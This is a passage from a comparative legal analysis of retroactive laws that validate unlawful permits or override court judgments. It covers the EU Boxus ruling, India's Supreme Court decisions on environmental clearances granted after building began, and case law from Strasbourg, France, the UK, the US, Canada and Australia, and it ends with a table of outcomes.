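The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the Conseil d'État on 18 October 2011 in *Antoine Boxus and Others v Région wallonne*. It held that a legislative act is exempt from the directive only if it has the same effect as an ordinary permit and the legislature has actually examined the project.

To serve as a permit, the act must give the developer the right to build and must cover every part of the project relevant to the environmental assessment. To examine the project properly, legislators need at least the information a developer would have to give officials. For a runway extension, this would include the site, design and size, the main environmental effects, and the measures to avoid or reduce them. Legislators may use a file that officials compiled earlier. But an act that simply ratifies an existing permit and cites overriding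 reasons is not enough unless legislators have really examined the project.

The judges left the Belgian courts to decide whether the Walloon parliament had met this test. Those courts had to look at the preparatory documents and the debates as well as the decree. Judges often avoid asking how carefully a legislature considered a bill, so this is an unusual task for them.

The Court also held that if national law gives no court the power to carry out this check, any court hearing a case within its normal jurisdiction must do so, and must disapply any act that fails it. The Conseil d'État could therefore ignore the decree that had taken the residents' cases away from it. Disapplying an act is a much stronger remedy than a British declaration of incompatibility, which leaves an Act in force.

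The Constitutional Court had asked similar questions in *Marie-Noëlle Solvay and Others v Région wallonne* (2012), and the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same test to the Aarhus Convention. It also considered the Habitats Directive, under which a legislature, like any other authority, may approve a project on an important nature site only after making sure that the project will not harm the site. The Conseil d'État had already found the assessment for the La Hulpe management centre incomplete, and the region's own nature authority had contradicted the assessment.

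The directive makes an exception for projects that serve an overriding public interest. The Court held that merely building a company's management centre could not qualify, although a private project might in exceptional circumstances. The Walloon parliament had described the centre and the railway in the same words, but under the directive a court may examine whether a project is in the public interest even if a legislature has declared that it is.

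The Boxus test concerns how a legislature reached its decision more than whether the decision was wise, so a parliament that studies the file and debates the project can still approve it. The EU has since narrowed the exemption. The old provision no longer applies to projects begun after 16 May 2017, according to an account by ClientEarth, an environmental law group, of a later case about Belgian nuclear reactors. In that case the Court refused to exempt an extension of the reactors' lifetime, even though a legislative act had authorised it.

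### What happened to the Walloon permits

Neither judgment cancelled a permit, because in such cases the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court applies it. The Constitutional Court appears to have annulled the ratifications in November 2012. That would have returned the permits to the Conseil d'État, which could still uphold any that met the ordinary rules. It is less clear what happened to each permit, but both airports have remained in use.

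The Court of Justice ruled in Boxus more than three years after the decree, when the permits at issue were between five and eight years old. A developer could have finished much of the work by then. Even if a court then annuls a permit, it may be reluctant to order a runway removed.

### What outside supervision adds, and how long it takes

A legislature can change its own statutes when a ruling is inconvenient, but not obligations imposed from outside. The Althing could stop appeals to its board in under two weeks, but it could not remove the right of review in the directive. The Walloon parliament could remove cases from the Conseil d'État under Belgian law, but EU law gave the Conseil d'État grounds to resume hearing them.

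An EU law can restrain a regional parliament in Belgium more effectively than anything restrains the EU's own legislators. When those legislators overrode the EDPS's order on Europol, only the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights ranked above their regulation, and the EDPS had no standing to invoke them.

The Icelandic and Belgian procedures also offer different kinds of help. A Belgian judge can disapply a statute in the case at hand, so the residents themselves could benefit. EEA law does not generally require Icelandic judges to do the same. ESA can press a government to amend its law and can sue it in the EFTA Court, but it can't annul a fish farm's licence. In this case it mainly achieved a better law for future disputes. However, people can complain to ESA without the direct interest that an ordinary Icelandic court would require.

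Proceedings were also slow outside fish farming. ESA opened a case about Iceland's restrictions on taxi licences in 2017 and was still sending Iceland formal notices about taxis seven years later (EFTA Surveillance Authority, 2024). A government that wants to protect a project for a year or two has little to fear from proceedings this long.

Icelandic courts can get an answer faster by asking the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion. The Reykjavik District Court received one in about seven months in *Ólafur Þór Jónsson and others v The National Energy Authority of Iceland* (2025), a dispute about groundwater and environmental assessment. But a national court can request an opinion only while hearing a case, and the 2018 amendment had made it hard for environmental groups to bring one.

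## India's environmental clearances granted after building had begun

In Iceland and Wallonia, parliaments voted to protect projects whose permits had failed or were under challenge. India's environment ministry did something similar without legislation. Its own rules required developers to obtain an environmental clearance before they started building, but it repeatedly let violators apply afterwards. The National Green Tribunal, a specialist body that decides environmental disputes, struck down two of these amnesties in 2015. The Supreme Court has ruled on their successors three times since May 2025. Its latest judgment, of 29 July 2026, ended the most permissive scheme but kept the clearances already granted under it.

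### Why the clearance has to come first

The Environment (Protection) Act 1986 lets the Indian government make detailed rules by notification, a form of delegated legislation. A 1994 notification introduced environmental clearance, and its 2006 replacement explicitly required clearance to be "prior". Until a listed project has clearance, the developer may do nothing on the site except secure the land.

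The Supreme Court of India's *Vanashakti v. Union of India* (2026) describes the four stages of environmental clearance. Officials decide whether a project needs an impact study, then decide what the study must cover. People the project would affect can then comment or object. Finally, experts weigh the likely harm, the developer's plans to reduce it, and the objections.

All of this assumes that the site is untouched. Suppose a company wants to build a factory where a village has a pond. Before work starts, experts can record what lives in the pond, officials can ask for a different site, and villagers can object while the pond can still be saved. Once the factory stands, the experts have to guess what lived there and, as with the Icelandic fish farms, nobody will seriously consider another site. A hearing can then do little more than influence the terms on which the factory stays, which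 is why the Court compared it to a post-mortem.

Until April 2024, starting to build without environmental clearance was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to Rs 100,000, or both. It now carries civil penalties. Neither the Environment (Protection) Act nor the 2006 notification specified what should happen to the building itself, and the environment ministry used amnesties to address this.

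### The early amnesties and the Tribunal's ruling

Under the 1994 rules, the ministry had repeatedly issued circulars extending the deadline for late applicants, most recently in May 2002. It returned to the practice under the 2006 rules, issuing office memoranda (administrative instructions) in 2010, 2012 and 2013.

The Tribunal quashed the 2012 and 2013 memoranda in July 2015 in *S.P. Muthuraman v. Union of India*, a case about construction projects that had gone ahead without clearance. It held that a memorandum could not change the substance of a notification, which ranks above it. It also warned that "repetitive condonation of violation of law" would encourage people to break the law again.

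The ministry addressed the objection about rank by issuing a notification. It published a draft in May 2016, considered objections and issued the final version on 14 March 2017. Only projects already in breach on that day could apply, and they had six months to do so. A court later allowed 30 more days, up to 13 April 2018. Experts appointed by the central government examined every application, including those that state authorities would normally have handled. Developers had to pay for the damage. The ministry argued that this was better than leaving such projects "unregulated and unchecked". Its lawyer assured the Madras High Court that the window was "only a one-time measure".

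In April 2020, the Supreme Court held in *Alembic Pharmaceuticals v. Rohit Prajapati* that the 2002 circular could not override the requirement of prior clearance. In 2017 it had called retrospective clearance "completely alien to environmental jurisprudence" in *Common Cause*, a case about illegal mining. Yet in *Alembic* the court refused to close the factories, which had operated for years and had since obtained clearances. It ordered each to pay Rs 100 million instead.

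### The operating procedure of 2021

In May 2021 the Tribunal told the ministry to write a proper procedure for handling violations. The ministry responded on 7 July with another office memorandum, citing the Tribunal as its authority. The Tribunal had rejected the same kind of instrument six years earlier. The Supreme Court later held that the Tribunal had asked for a way to identify violators, assess the damage and make them repair it, and had not authorised a permanent amnesty.

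The 2021 procedure had no closing date and covered projects begun after the 2017 window. If the law would never have permitted a project, the developer had to close or demolish it. Any other project had to stay closed until it obtained clearance, but could then continue. The developer owed 1 per cent of the project's cost, plus 0.25 per cent of turnover during the violation if the project was already operating. Developers who reported themselves paid half these amounts. Developers also had to fund environmental repairs.

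The charge was small compared with what a developer could gain by starting early. Suppose that in 2022 a company opened a shopping centre a year earlier than the law allowed. The centre cost Rs 1 billion to build and earned Rs 80 million in rent that year. The company would owe Rs 10 million for the building and Rs 200,000 for the rent, or half the total, about Rs 5.1 million, if it reported itself. Even after repairs and running costs, it could easily profit from opening early, unless it were prosecuted. The civil penalties in force since April 2024 are a stronger deterrent if officials impose them. A company can owe up to Rs 100,000 for each day of a continuing breach, or almost Rs 110 million over three years.

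A clearance under the 2021 procedure took effect only from the day officials issued it, so it did not make the earlier construction lawful. Like the Europol articles, it was retroactive only in the broad sense.

### The judgment of May 2025

One petition against the 2017 notification dates from 2019. The environmental group Vanashakti later challenged the 2021 procedure, and the Supreme Court suspended it on 2 January 2024. In August 2024 the Madras High Court quashed the procedure for the future in a separate case, finding that the ministry had turned an exception into a "new normal".

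On 16 May 2025 Justices Abhay Oka and Ujjal Bhuyan struck down both the 2017 notification and the 2021 procedure. Oka wrote that the offenders were companies, property developers, public enterprises and mining businesses that had knowingly broken the law, and so deserved no sympathy. They would have to demolish what they had built, even if they had paid a penalty. The order forbade the government to provide for late clearances "in any form or manner", according to Verdictum, a legal news site.

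The judgment left in place the clearances that officials had already granted, so the developers at risk were mainly those whose applications were still pending.

### Why two of three judges recalled it

The developers' association CREDAI asked the Court to reconsider. The judges dealt with nearly 40 requests to review or modify the ruling, according to Rediff's *Judge dissents as CJI-led bench recalls pro-green order* (2025). On 18 November 2025 they recalled the ruling by two votes to one.

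Chief Justice B.R. Gavai's main practical concern was the public projects awaiting clearance. The central government had 24, worth about Rs 83 billion, and the states had 29, worth about Rs 112 billion, or roughly US$2.2 billion in all. They included a 962-bed hospital in Odisha, an airport in Karnataka and plants for treating industrial waste water. Gavai considered these projects permissible apart from the missing clearance. He reasoned that demolishing them, obtaining clearance and building them again would cause more pollution than the May judgment prevented.

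His legal argument was that the May bench had overlooked earlier decisions. Both *Common Cause* and *Alembic* condemned late clearance but let the businesses continue on conditions. In three later cases, *Electrosteel*, *Pahwa Plastics* and *D. Swamy*, the Court had accepted late clearances more openly. Two judges who disagree with an earlier bench of two must refer the question to a larger bench, and the May judges had not done so. Justice K. Vinod Chandran agreed that the omissions justified a new hearing, but took no position on whether the ministry's instruments were valid.

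### Bhuyan's dissent

Bhuyan, the remaining judge from the May bench, thought his colleagues had treated an exception as the general rule. The Indian constitution lets the Supreme Court make special orders to do "complete justice" in a particular case. Bhuyan argued that using this power to spare a factory did not change the law for everyone else. In his view, the three later cases were the ones that had ignored binding precedent.

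Bhuyan also objected to how the majority treated two principles of Indian environmental law. The precautionary principle requires people to prevent harm, while the polluter pays principle makes them pay for harm they have caused. He thought payment should not replace prevention. Verdictum quotes him citing Delhi's "deadly" smog and urging the Court not to backtrack. Law and Other Things' *Nature vs. Necessity* likewise criticises the majority for seeming to put payment first without properly reconciling the two principles.

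On the pending projects, he argued more practically that the Court did not have to recall the whole May judgment. It could have modified the paragraph that already protected existing clearances to accommodate individual applicants. This is a strong objection, because the public projects Gavai described could justify an exception for hospitals without justifying one for every property developer.

### What the Court decided in July 2026

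Three different judges reheard the case. On 29 July 2026, in a unanimous judgment written by Justice Joymalya Bagchi, they upheld the 2017 notification and quashed the 2021 procedure, but only for the future.

The Supreme Court of India first filled the gap in the 2006 rules by holding that a developer who builds without clearance must in principle restore the site, which can mean closing or demolishing the project, and pay for the damage. The ministry can make exceptions only by notification. The 2017 instrument met that requirement because the ministry had published a draft, considered objections and laid the final version before Parliament. It also applied to a fixed group of existing projects for a limited time.

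The 2021 procedure failed because it was an administrative instruction that replaced the rule instead of supplementing it. The Court also found that the scheme, which had no end date, breached the constitutional rights to equality and life, so a properly made notification would probably not have saved it. The scheme treated developers who had ignored the law much like those who had obeyed it, and let almost any otherwise permissible project obtain clearance later by paying.

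The judgment partly supports each side in the November dispute. The new bench accepted Gavai's view that the ministry could offer an amnesty, as far as 2017 was concerned. But it rejected a key statement in *Electrosteel* and overruled *Pahwa Plastics* and *D. Swamy* on the 2021 procedure. It therefore agreed with Bhuyan that some of the precedents the May judges had supposedly overlooked were wrong.

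The 2017 notification may not meet the Court's demanding test for future amnesties. The Court required a "supervening public interest", such as the savings of people who have bought flats, the jobs of factory workers or the need for a hospital. A developer's own losses do not justify an exception. Bagchi criticised the 2021 procedure for not selecting projects on this basis, yet the 2017 notification, as he described it, was open to any project that was in breach on the day the ministry issued it. Its stricter assessment and fixed deadline made it narrower than the 2021 procedure, but it did not select more deserving projects.

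For existing projects, the 2026 judgment was more lenient than the one the Court had recalled.

| Decision | What the judges rejected | What happened to existing projects |
|---|---|---|
| *Alembic*, April 2020 | 2002 circular | Factories stayed open and paid Rs 100 million each |
| Madras High Court, August 2024 | 2021 procedure, for the future | Pending applications could continue |
| Supreme Court, May 2025 | 2017 notification and 2021 procedure | Granted clearances stood, but pending applications had no protection |
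| Supreme Court, July 2026 | 2021 procedure, for the future | Granted clearances stood, and pending applications could continue |

The 2026 judges also let officials reconsider applications dismissed only because of the suspension or the May judgment. Opponents can still challenge an individual clearance on its merits, but nobody can file a new application under either scheme. The Court did not state how many clearances it was protecting. The figure of about Rs 195 billion covers only the public projects that were waiting, not the total value of everything the two schemes legalised.

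### How sunk investment grows during a dispute

The longer a dispute lasts, the harder it becomes to enforce the original rule. Suppose the shopping centre's developer spends Rs 50 million a month for 20 months, and a resident complains after four, when Rs 200 million has gone into foundations and a concrete frame. If a court rules 16 months later, the building is finished, has cost Rs 1 billion, and has shops, staff and customers. Demolition would then be much more expensive but bring hardly any more environmental benefit, because the worst damage may have occurred in the first week, when workers cleared the trees.

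The money a developer has already spent is a poor reason to keep a building, since continuing to break the law will not recover it. The legitimate considerations are the building's future usefulness and the cost of removing it, but a developer can increase both by building quickly. The developer can also sell flats to families or hire workers, who have done nothing wrong and would suffer from a closure. The Court recognised this danger and said that none of its earlier decisions allowed someone to build first and then demand clearance because the work was complete.

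An early order to stop work would limit the problem. The 2021 procedure did require projects to stay closed until they obtained clearance, but that helps little if officials discover the breach after the building is finished. The Court suspended the procedure in January 2024, which stopped officials from granting clearances but did not remove any buildings. By the final judgment two and a half years later, the hospitals and other public works had become one of the Court's two reasons for sparing pending projects. The other was the legal uncertainty, which the Court's own changes of direction had increased.

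The government's conflict of interest makes the problem worse. The state was itself the developer of the 53 projects that Gavai counted, so the authorities responsible for enforcing the rule had also broken it. Under the civil penalties, the head of a central government department that breaks the rule can lose one month's basic salary, a trivial sum compared with the cost of a hospital. The judges wanted any future amnesty to include personal penalties for officials responsible for deliberate breaches, but imposed none themselves.

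### Would demolition do more environmental harm?

Gavai's environmental argument is right for some projects. He relied partly on a case about a lake in Mumbai that the authorities had filled in and turned into a park. Restoring the lake would have meant cutting down the mature trees that had since grown there. In *D. Swamy*, closing a medical waste treatment plant could have increased pollution. There is also a good case for keeping a hospital that the government would rebuild in the same form on the same site, because demolition would double the construction work and save nothing.

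The argument is much weaker if the developer would not rebuild, or if officials would have required a smaller project or a different site. Closing or demolishing a polluting factory would also prevent the harm it does every year it operates. Even in a finished building, an offending floor or wing can sometimes be removed. Deciding which course is better requires comparing the harm from removing the project with the harm from keeping it over its remaining life.

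The 2021 procedure required an assessment of the damage a project had already done, but not of the harm that removing it would cause. Officials could therefore let a project stay without checking the main environmental reason for doing so. Gavai's conclusion about the public works covered varied projects, some of which may have been easier to remove or alter than others.

Comparing the harm of demolishing a building with the harm of keeping it leaves out the effect on other developers. Keeping a finished shopping centre may be better for that site, but it may also encourage others to start building without clearance. Heavy payments can reduce this effect without demolition. In *Goel Ganga Developers*, an earlier case about an oversized housing development, the Court protected people who had bought flats but made the developer pay Rs 1 billion or 10 per cent of the project's cost, whichever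 was higher. That is at least ten times the basic charge under the 2021 procedure.

In *A weak legal foundation* (Dutta, 2026), the lawyer Ritwick Dutta argues that the latest judgment is unlikely to deter future violators. He also objects to the judges balancing development against the environment, because the Court held in 1993 that legislators had already struck that balance. The second criticism is less convincing here, since Parliament gave the ministry power to amend its own rules. But he is probably right about deterrence. The Court barred another amnesty by administrative order but left the ministry free to issue a new notification for a limited group of projects. The promise that the 2017 window would be the only one does not prevent this either, because the Court held in 2022 that a lawyer's assurance could not stop the government from amending a notification. A developer who starts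 building without clearance today can't use either old scheme, but can still hope for a new one.

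## How often courts undo retroactive laws

No one seems to have systematically counted how often courts undo retroactive laws. The reported decisions suggest that European courts do it fairly often, Indian courts occasionally, and American, Canadian and Australian courts rarely outside criminal law. Most of these decisions concern laws that overrode a court judgment or interfered with a lawsuit, and very few concern an overseer's finding.

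### The European Court of Human Rights

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing, and a government undermines that right if it changes the law to win a lawsuit it is losing. Legislatures may pass retroactive civil laws, but they may not use them to influence the outcome of a pending case without "compelling grounds of the general interest", according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024). The state's financial interests alone are not enough.

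The test goes back to the European Court of Human Rights' *Stran Greek Refineries and Stratis Andreadis v. Greece* (1994). Under the military dictatorship, Greece had signed a contract with Stran for an oil refinery, and the later elected government cancelled the contract. In February 1984 arbitrators ordered the state to pay compensation, and two Greek courts rejected its challenge to the award. According to a summary on Lexploria, a legal database, the judge preparing the final appeal had already proposed dismissing it. In May 1987, just before the hearing, Parliament declared awards of this kind invalid, extinguished the claims behind them and cancelled the pending proceedings. The European Court found that Greece had breached both the right to a fair hearing and the right to property.

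France lost a less extreme case, *Zielinski and Pradal and Gonzalez*, in 1999. Social security staff in Alsace and Moselle had sued for a pay supplement, and French courts disagreed about how to calculate it. In January 1994 Parliament retroactively fixed the supplement at a lower level than the staff claimed. France's Constitutional Council had approved the law, but the Strasbourg judges held that the cost did not justify it. They also held that the conflicting judgments did not justify it, because lower courts often disagree and a country's highest court can settle the question without Parliament.

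*Lecarpentier et autre c. France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2006, resembles the ANZ dispute in New Zealand. A couple's home loan offer did not show how much of each instalment would repay the capital and how much was interest. In June 1995 a Paris court made the lender forfeit part of its interest. In April 1996, while the case was on appeal, Parliament passed a law that deemed most such offers valid if lenders had issued them before the end of 1994. *Protection du consommateur* (1998) reports that the law applied to pending lawsuits and that borrowers were soon arguing in French courts that it breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Constitutional Council had accepted that the banking system was under threat, but the European Court found no evidence of this and held that France had breached the couple's right to property.

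The best-known case in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a retroactive law is *National & Provincial Building Society*, which the United Kingdom won in 1997. In 1986 the government changed how it taxed the interest that building societies paid to savers, and issued regulations for the transition. The Woolwich society challenged the regulations, and in 1990 the House of Lords found them invalid on a technical point. Parliament validated them in 1991 but exempted any society that had sued before July 1986, which meant only the Woolwich. Other societies then failed to recover their tax. The judges thought that Parliament's intention to tax the interest had always been obvious, and that the societies were trying to exploit a drafting defect before Parliament could correct it.

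That case and *Lecarpentier* both involved a technical fault and a possible windfall. The clearest difference is that the British societies had always known Parliament intended to tax them, whereas under French law, lenders were always supposed to pay for leaving out the repayment table.

The most detailed recent statement of the test is in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Vegotex International S.A. v. Belgium* (2022). Vegotex disputed a tax bill of about €299,000 and a penalty of half as much. Belgian tax offices had long sent formal demands to keep the five-year time limit on disputed debts from expiring. In October 2002 the Court of Cassation held that such demands had no effect, but in July 2004 Parliament restored the old practice, including for pending cases.

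The judges considered whether the case law that Parliament overturned was settled, how and when Parliament acted, whether people could have foreseen the law, and how far its effects went. All four factors favoured Belgium. Most lower courts had accepted the old practice, Parliament had quickly signalled that it would respond to the 2002 ruling, and no court had yet declared Vegotex's debt expired. The company had not raised the time limit until 2004, so it "hoped rather than expected" to benefit.

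An article on the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2023) argues that the judges did not apply the strict scrutiny they claim to. The criticism has some force, because Belgium's justice minister had told Parliament that the time limit had expired in only "a relatively small number of cases", so it is not obvious that the reasons for a retroactive law were compelling.

An overseer's finding could still help claimants under the *Vegotex* approach, as evidence that a practice was not settled. But the European Court of Human Rights notes in its guide that laws passed before a lawsuit begins may raise no issue under Article 6, so a government that legislates after the finding but before anyone sues may avoid the test.

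People who have not yet sued may still be protected. A claim for compensation can count as property before its owner goes to court, and the Convention protects property separately from Article 6. The European Court of Human Rights may also have widened Article 6 in *Simoncini v. San Marino*. San Marino had annulled a judge's appointment and passed a retroactive law that made his lawsuit unwinnable. It appears to have acted before he sued, while rival candidates were challenging the appointment, but the Court still found no compelling reason for the law.

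### France

France's Constitutional Council can review a law before it takes effect, if senior office-holders or 60 members of either chamber ask it to. Since 2010, parties to a lawsuit have also been able to challenge laws already in force. The Council's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2014-695 DC du 24 juillet 2014* (2014) lists five conditions a validation law must meet.

- It must leave final court judgments intact.
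- It must not impose retroactive punishments.
- It must not validate an act that breaches the constitution, unless the law's own aim has constitutional rank.
- It must define its scope strictly.
- It must serve a compelling general interest.

The last condition used to require only a "sufficient" general interest. In February 2014 the Council raised the standard to match Strasbourg's, completing a shift that had begun about fifteen years earlier, around the time of *Zielinski*.

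Even under the old standard, the Council struck down some laws. In January 2005 it rejected one meant to protect new tram lines in Strasbourg and four other cities. The law would have covered faults including inadequate environmental impact studies, as in the Icelandic salmon licences. The Council held that neither delay nor cost was a good enough reason for the law. It added that owners could have lost their land under an order that a court had annulled.

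The structured-loans dispute shows that a legislature can lose in court and then succeed with a narrower law. Many French councils and hospitals had taken out loans whose interest rates followed complicated formulas, some linked to the Swiss franc, and their payments rose steeply after the financial crisis. French lenders must state a loan's overall annual cost, including fees. In February 2013 a court in Nanterre found that a lender had agreed a loan by fax without giving this figure. The court replaced the agreed interest rate with the statutory rate, which was 0.04 per cent that year.

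In the budget law for 2014, Parliament tried to validate every loan to a company, local council or other organisation that lacked the figure, whether or not the loan was structured. The Council struck down the validation on 29 December 2013 because its scope was too broad. It left in place a fund, created by the same law, of up to €100 million a year for at most fifteen years to help public borrowers with risky loans.

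The second law covered only structured loans to public bodies. It validated the interest only if the contract set out the repayments, their frequency, and either their number or the length of the loan. A lender that had understated the annual cost had to refund the difference. The Council approved this version on 24 July 2014, less than seven months after rejecting the first.

The government had estimated the risk at €17 billion, with more than €10 billion from the loans themselves and another €7 billion from having to wind up the public lender SFIL, which had only €1.5 billion of its own capital. The deputies who opposed the law disputed these figures, but the Council replied that some uncertainty was unavoidable with so many different lawsuits pending. This was more generous to the government than the approach in *Lecarpentier*, especially as the state owned most of SFIL and so stood to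 benefit from the law. According to a commentary by the law firm Seban & Associés, *La sécurisation des emprunts structurés* (2015), the law also affected public borrowers already in court.

### The United Kingdom

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and a declaration of incompatibility may achieve little, as the jobseekers dispute shows. The government had cut the benefits of people who failed to take part in back-to-work schemes, some of which involved unpaid work. On 12 February 2013, in a case brought by Caitlin Reilly and another claimant, the Court of Appeal found that the regulations behind some of these schemes were invalid and that officials' letters to claimants had not explained enough.

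Six weeks later the UK Parliament passed the *Jobseekers (Back to Work Schemes) Act 2013*, which required courts to treat the regulations as valid "for all purposes". The minister was already appealing to the Supreme Court. The High Court's *Reilly (No. 2) & Anor v SSWP* (2014) quotes the resulting order, which allowed the appeal "on the basis only" that the Act had come into force.

In that second case, the High Court declared the Act incompatible with the right to a fair hearing. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Retrospective legislation that interfered with judicial ruling violated the Convention* (2014) reports that the judge rejected a separate argument based on the right to property. The New Law Journal's *Social security* (2016) reports that the Court of Appeal confirmed the breach on 29 April 2016, but only for people who had already appealed against their penalties. Parliament's validation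 of everyone else's penalties stood.

The government did not publish a draft remedial order until June 2018, and the final order came into force only in October 2020, seven and a half years after the Act. A remedial order lets ministers amend an Act that breaches human rights if both Houses of Parliament approve. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Jobseekers (Back to Work Schemes) Act 2013* (2020) estimates that about 5,000 people might be eligible, at a total cost of £0.9 million to £1.86 million. Without the Act, the government might have had to repay up to £130 million. On these estimates, the declaration led to repayments of at most about 1.4 per cent of that sum, or roughly £370 for each eligible person.

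### The United States

The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. In most cases, retroactive civil laws need only a rational purpose, so opponents tend to challenge them under the separation of powers. That doctrine strongly protects final judgments but offers almost no protection in pending cases.

In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a law because it reopened final judgments. In 1991, the Court had set a short time limit for certain securities fraud suits, and judges dismissed existing suits as too late. Congress then passed the law, which required courts to reinstate those suits. The Court held that Congress could not do this once the time for appeal had passed, because the judgment was by then the judiciary's final decision in the case. The law had helped investors who were suing a company, but the same principle would protect a claimant who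 had won a final judgment against the government.

*Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992) shows how much freedom Congress has before that point. Environmental groups had sued to stop logging in old forests where the northern spotted owl lived. In 1989 Congress set new logging rules for those forests and declared that following them would satisfy the laws at issue in two lawsuits it identified by name and number. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had changed the law rather than told judges how to apply the old one. The distinction is a fine one, since in practice the environmental groups lost their main arguments.

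The Court went further in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016). Congress had passed a law to help victims of terrorism collect about US$1.75 billion from Iran's central bank, and the law applied to a single case identified by its docket number. Six justices upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that Congress had in effect chosen the winner.

A closer parallel to retroactive legalisation is the immunity that Congress gave telephone companies in July 2008. The companies faced dozens of lawsuits for helping the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants after the attacks of September 2001. Under the law, a judge had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified, for example, that the government had assured the company in writing that the surveillance was lawful. The judge could review the certificate, but much of the evidence could remain secret.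 A federal appeals court upheld the immunity in December 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Customers could still sue the government itself, but those suits failed too, largely because of official secrecy.

Congress can legalise something that the Supreme Court has ordered removed. In 1852 the Court held that a bridge at Wheeling, then in Virginia, unlawfully obstructed ships on the Ohio River. Congress declared the bridge lawful that August. In 1856 the Court accepted that its removal order no longer had force, because the order concerned the future and the law had changed.

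A more recent law left judges almost nothing to decide. In June 2023 Congress approved all the federal permits for the Mountain Valley gas pipeline, several of which an appeals court had repeatedly annulled, and barred courts from reviewing them. The appeals court dismissed the pending challenges in August, and gas began to flow in June 2024.

These rules offer little protection to an overseer. *Plaut* protects the final judgments of courts, not agency orders. An order to stop a practice would be especially easy for a legislature to undo, because even the Supreme Court's order about the Wheeling bridge lost its force when Congress changed the law.

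### Canada and Australia

Canadian courts tolerate retroactive civil laws, as *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005) shows most clearly. Tobacco companies had challenged a law that let the province sue them for the past costs of treating smokers. The Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that the constitution does not require civil laws to apply only to the future. This law created liability for past conduct, but the court's reasoning applies equally to laws that excuse it.

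In an earlier case, a government came closer to legalising its own breach. For decades, Canada's veterans' department managed the pensions of disabled veterans who could not handle their own money, and mostly neither invested the funds nor paid interest. Parliament began paying interest in 1990 and barred all claims for earlier years. In *Authorson* (2003), the Supreme Court accepted that the government had owed these veterans a duty of care over their money, but upheld the bar because Parliament had written it clearly. A challenge to Ontario's law on the premier's phone logs would face the same difficulty if it relied on retroactivity alone.

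In Australia, a state parliament used a retroactive law to protect an overseer. In April 2015 the High Court ruled that the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), which investigates public corruption in New South Wales, had read its powers too broadly. The court held that conduct counted as corrupt only if it could lead officials to act improperly, so deceiving an honest official was not enough. The ruling cast doubt on years of ICAC's work. Three weeks later the state parliament validated what ICAC had done before the ruling, as if the wider reading had been correct.

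Travers Duncan, a mining businessman who was contesting ICAC's findings against him, argued that parliament had unlawfully told judges to treat invalid acts as valid. In *Duncan v. ICAC*, the High Court unanimously rejected this argument in September 2015, because parliament had changed the law itself and left the courts free to apply it. The validation had a good justification, since serious findings might otherwise have been overturned because of a disputed definition. But people in Duncan's position lost a defence that the country's highest court had just recognised. An overseer that benefits from such a law will also find it harder to object when parliament validates the acts of others.

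### India

Indian courts ask whether the legislature has removed the defect that a court found. The rule comes from *Prithvi Cotton Mills* (1969). A municipality in Gujarat had taxed factories on their capital value under a power to levy a "rate", but the Supreme Court had earlier held that a rate must depend on the rent a property could earn. The state legislature then retroactively redefined the word and validated the old taxes. The Court accepted this because its earlier decision would have been different under the new definition. It would have rejected a law that merely declared the decision not binding.

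The rule prevents a legislature from simply cancelling a judgment, but a competent drafter can often satisfy it by supplying the missing power retroactively. Satisfying the rule is much harder when the defect is a breach of the constitution, which an ordinary law cannot change.

In July 2021 India's Supreme Court struck down parts of an ordinance on the country's specialist tribunals. These included a minimum age of 50 for members and terms of only four years, which the Court thought would weaken the tribunals' independence. About a month later Parliament passed an Act with nearly the same provisions and backdated it to April. In *Madras Bar Association*, decided on 19 November 2025, the Court struck those provisions down because Parliament had repeated the defects. It also told the government to set up an independent commission for tribunals within four months. Two of the judges had recalled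 the ban on late environmental clearances the day before.

The decision matters for overseers because some of them are specialist tribunals, but it protected how the government appoints tribunal members rather than any particular ruling they had made.

### The decisions side by side

The years in this table run from the law to the main decision on it.

| Decision | What the law overrode or tried to prevent | Years |
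|---|---|---|
| **Struck down** | | |
| *Plaut*, US, 1995 | Final court judgments | 3 |
| Tram lines, France, 2005 | A pending court case | 0 |
| Stade de France, 2011 | Court challenges to a contract | 14 |
| Walloon permits, apparently 2012, after *Boxus* | Pending court cases | 4 |
| First structured-loans law, France, 2013 | Court judgments | 0 |
| Greek phone tapping, decision 465/2024 | An overseer's power | 3 |
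| *Madras Bar Association*, India, 2025 | A court judgment | 4 |
| *Vanashakti*, India, 2026, 2021 procedure only | The rule that a specialist tribunal had enforced | 5 |
| **Declared incompatible** | | |
| *Reilly*, UK, 2016 | A court judgment | 3 |
| **Damages only** | | |
| *Stran*, Greece, 1994 | An arbitration award that two courts had upheld | 8 |
| *Zielinski*, France, 1999 | Pending court cases | 6 |
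| *Lecarpentier*, France, 2006 | A court judgment under appeal | 10 |
| **Upheld** | | |
| Wheeling bridge, US, 1856 | A court's removal order | 4 |
| *Prithvi Cotton Mills*, India, 1969 | A court judgment | About 6 |
| *Robertson*, US, 1992 | Pending court cases | 2 |
| *National & Provincial*, UK, 1997 | A court judgment | 6 |
| *Authorson*, Canada, 2003 | Possible claims | 13 |
| *Imperial Tobacco*, Canada, 2005 | Nothing, since it created new claims | 5 |
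| Telephone companies, US, 2011 | Pending court cases | 3 |
| Second structured-loans law, France, 2014 | Court judgments | 0 |
| *Duncan*, Australia, 2015 | A court judgment against an overseer | Under 1 |
| *Bank Markazi*, US, 2016 | Defences in a pending case | 4 |
| *Vegotex*, Belgium, 2022 | Court judgments | 18 |
| **Not heard on the merits** | | |
| Canadian gun registry, repealed 2019 | An overseer's advisory finding | No decision |
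| Mountain Valley pipeline, US, 2023 | Court judgments and pending cases | Under 1 |
| Europol, EU, 2026 | An overseer's binding order | 4 |

Opponents of the law won something in 12 of these 26 disputes, but no court restored an overseer's finding that a legislature had overridden. The courts in the Europol and gun registry cases never reached the question of whether to do so. The Indian judges let the existing clearances stand, and the Greek judges restored an overseer's power but not a finding.

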